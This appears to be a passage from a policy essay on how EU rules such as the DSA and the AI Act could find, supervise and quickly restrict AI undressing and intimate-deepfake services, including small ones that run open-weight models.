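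The weak point of this arrangement is that small services would be hard to find, because they would report so little. Regulators would find some through larger services. For example, hundreds of people on Reddit have promoted undressing apps, so an audit of Reddit could give regulators a list of apps to test. Payment companies and search engines could provide similar leads. But a private group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers might never appear in anyone's records.

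A company may also object that it can look up its user count but can't predict what evidence will emerge next month. The law could reduce this uncertainty by setting the standard in advance, as the EU's new ban tries to do, and using evidence only to decide whether a service meets it. Companies would still argue about what "reasonable and adequate" means until courts or regulators had decided some cases.

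The EU already has several parts of a mixed rule, since the DSA sets reporting duties by size and the ban on intimate deepfakes applies to everyone. Size also helps decide who enforces the ban. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI systems built into the DSA's largest platforms and search engines, as well as most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A small nudification site that runs on someone else's model therefore usually falls to national authorities, some of which may have few people who can test it.

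Speed would matter under any of these rules. A service has four months to comply after the Commission puts it in the top tier. That may be reasonable for setting up audits, but Grok's output rose fourteenfold within nine days. To limit that kind of harm, a regulator would need the power to order a temporary block on one function while it examined the evidence.
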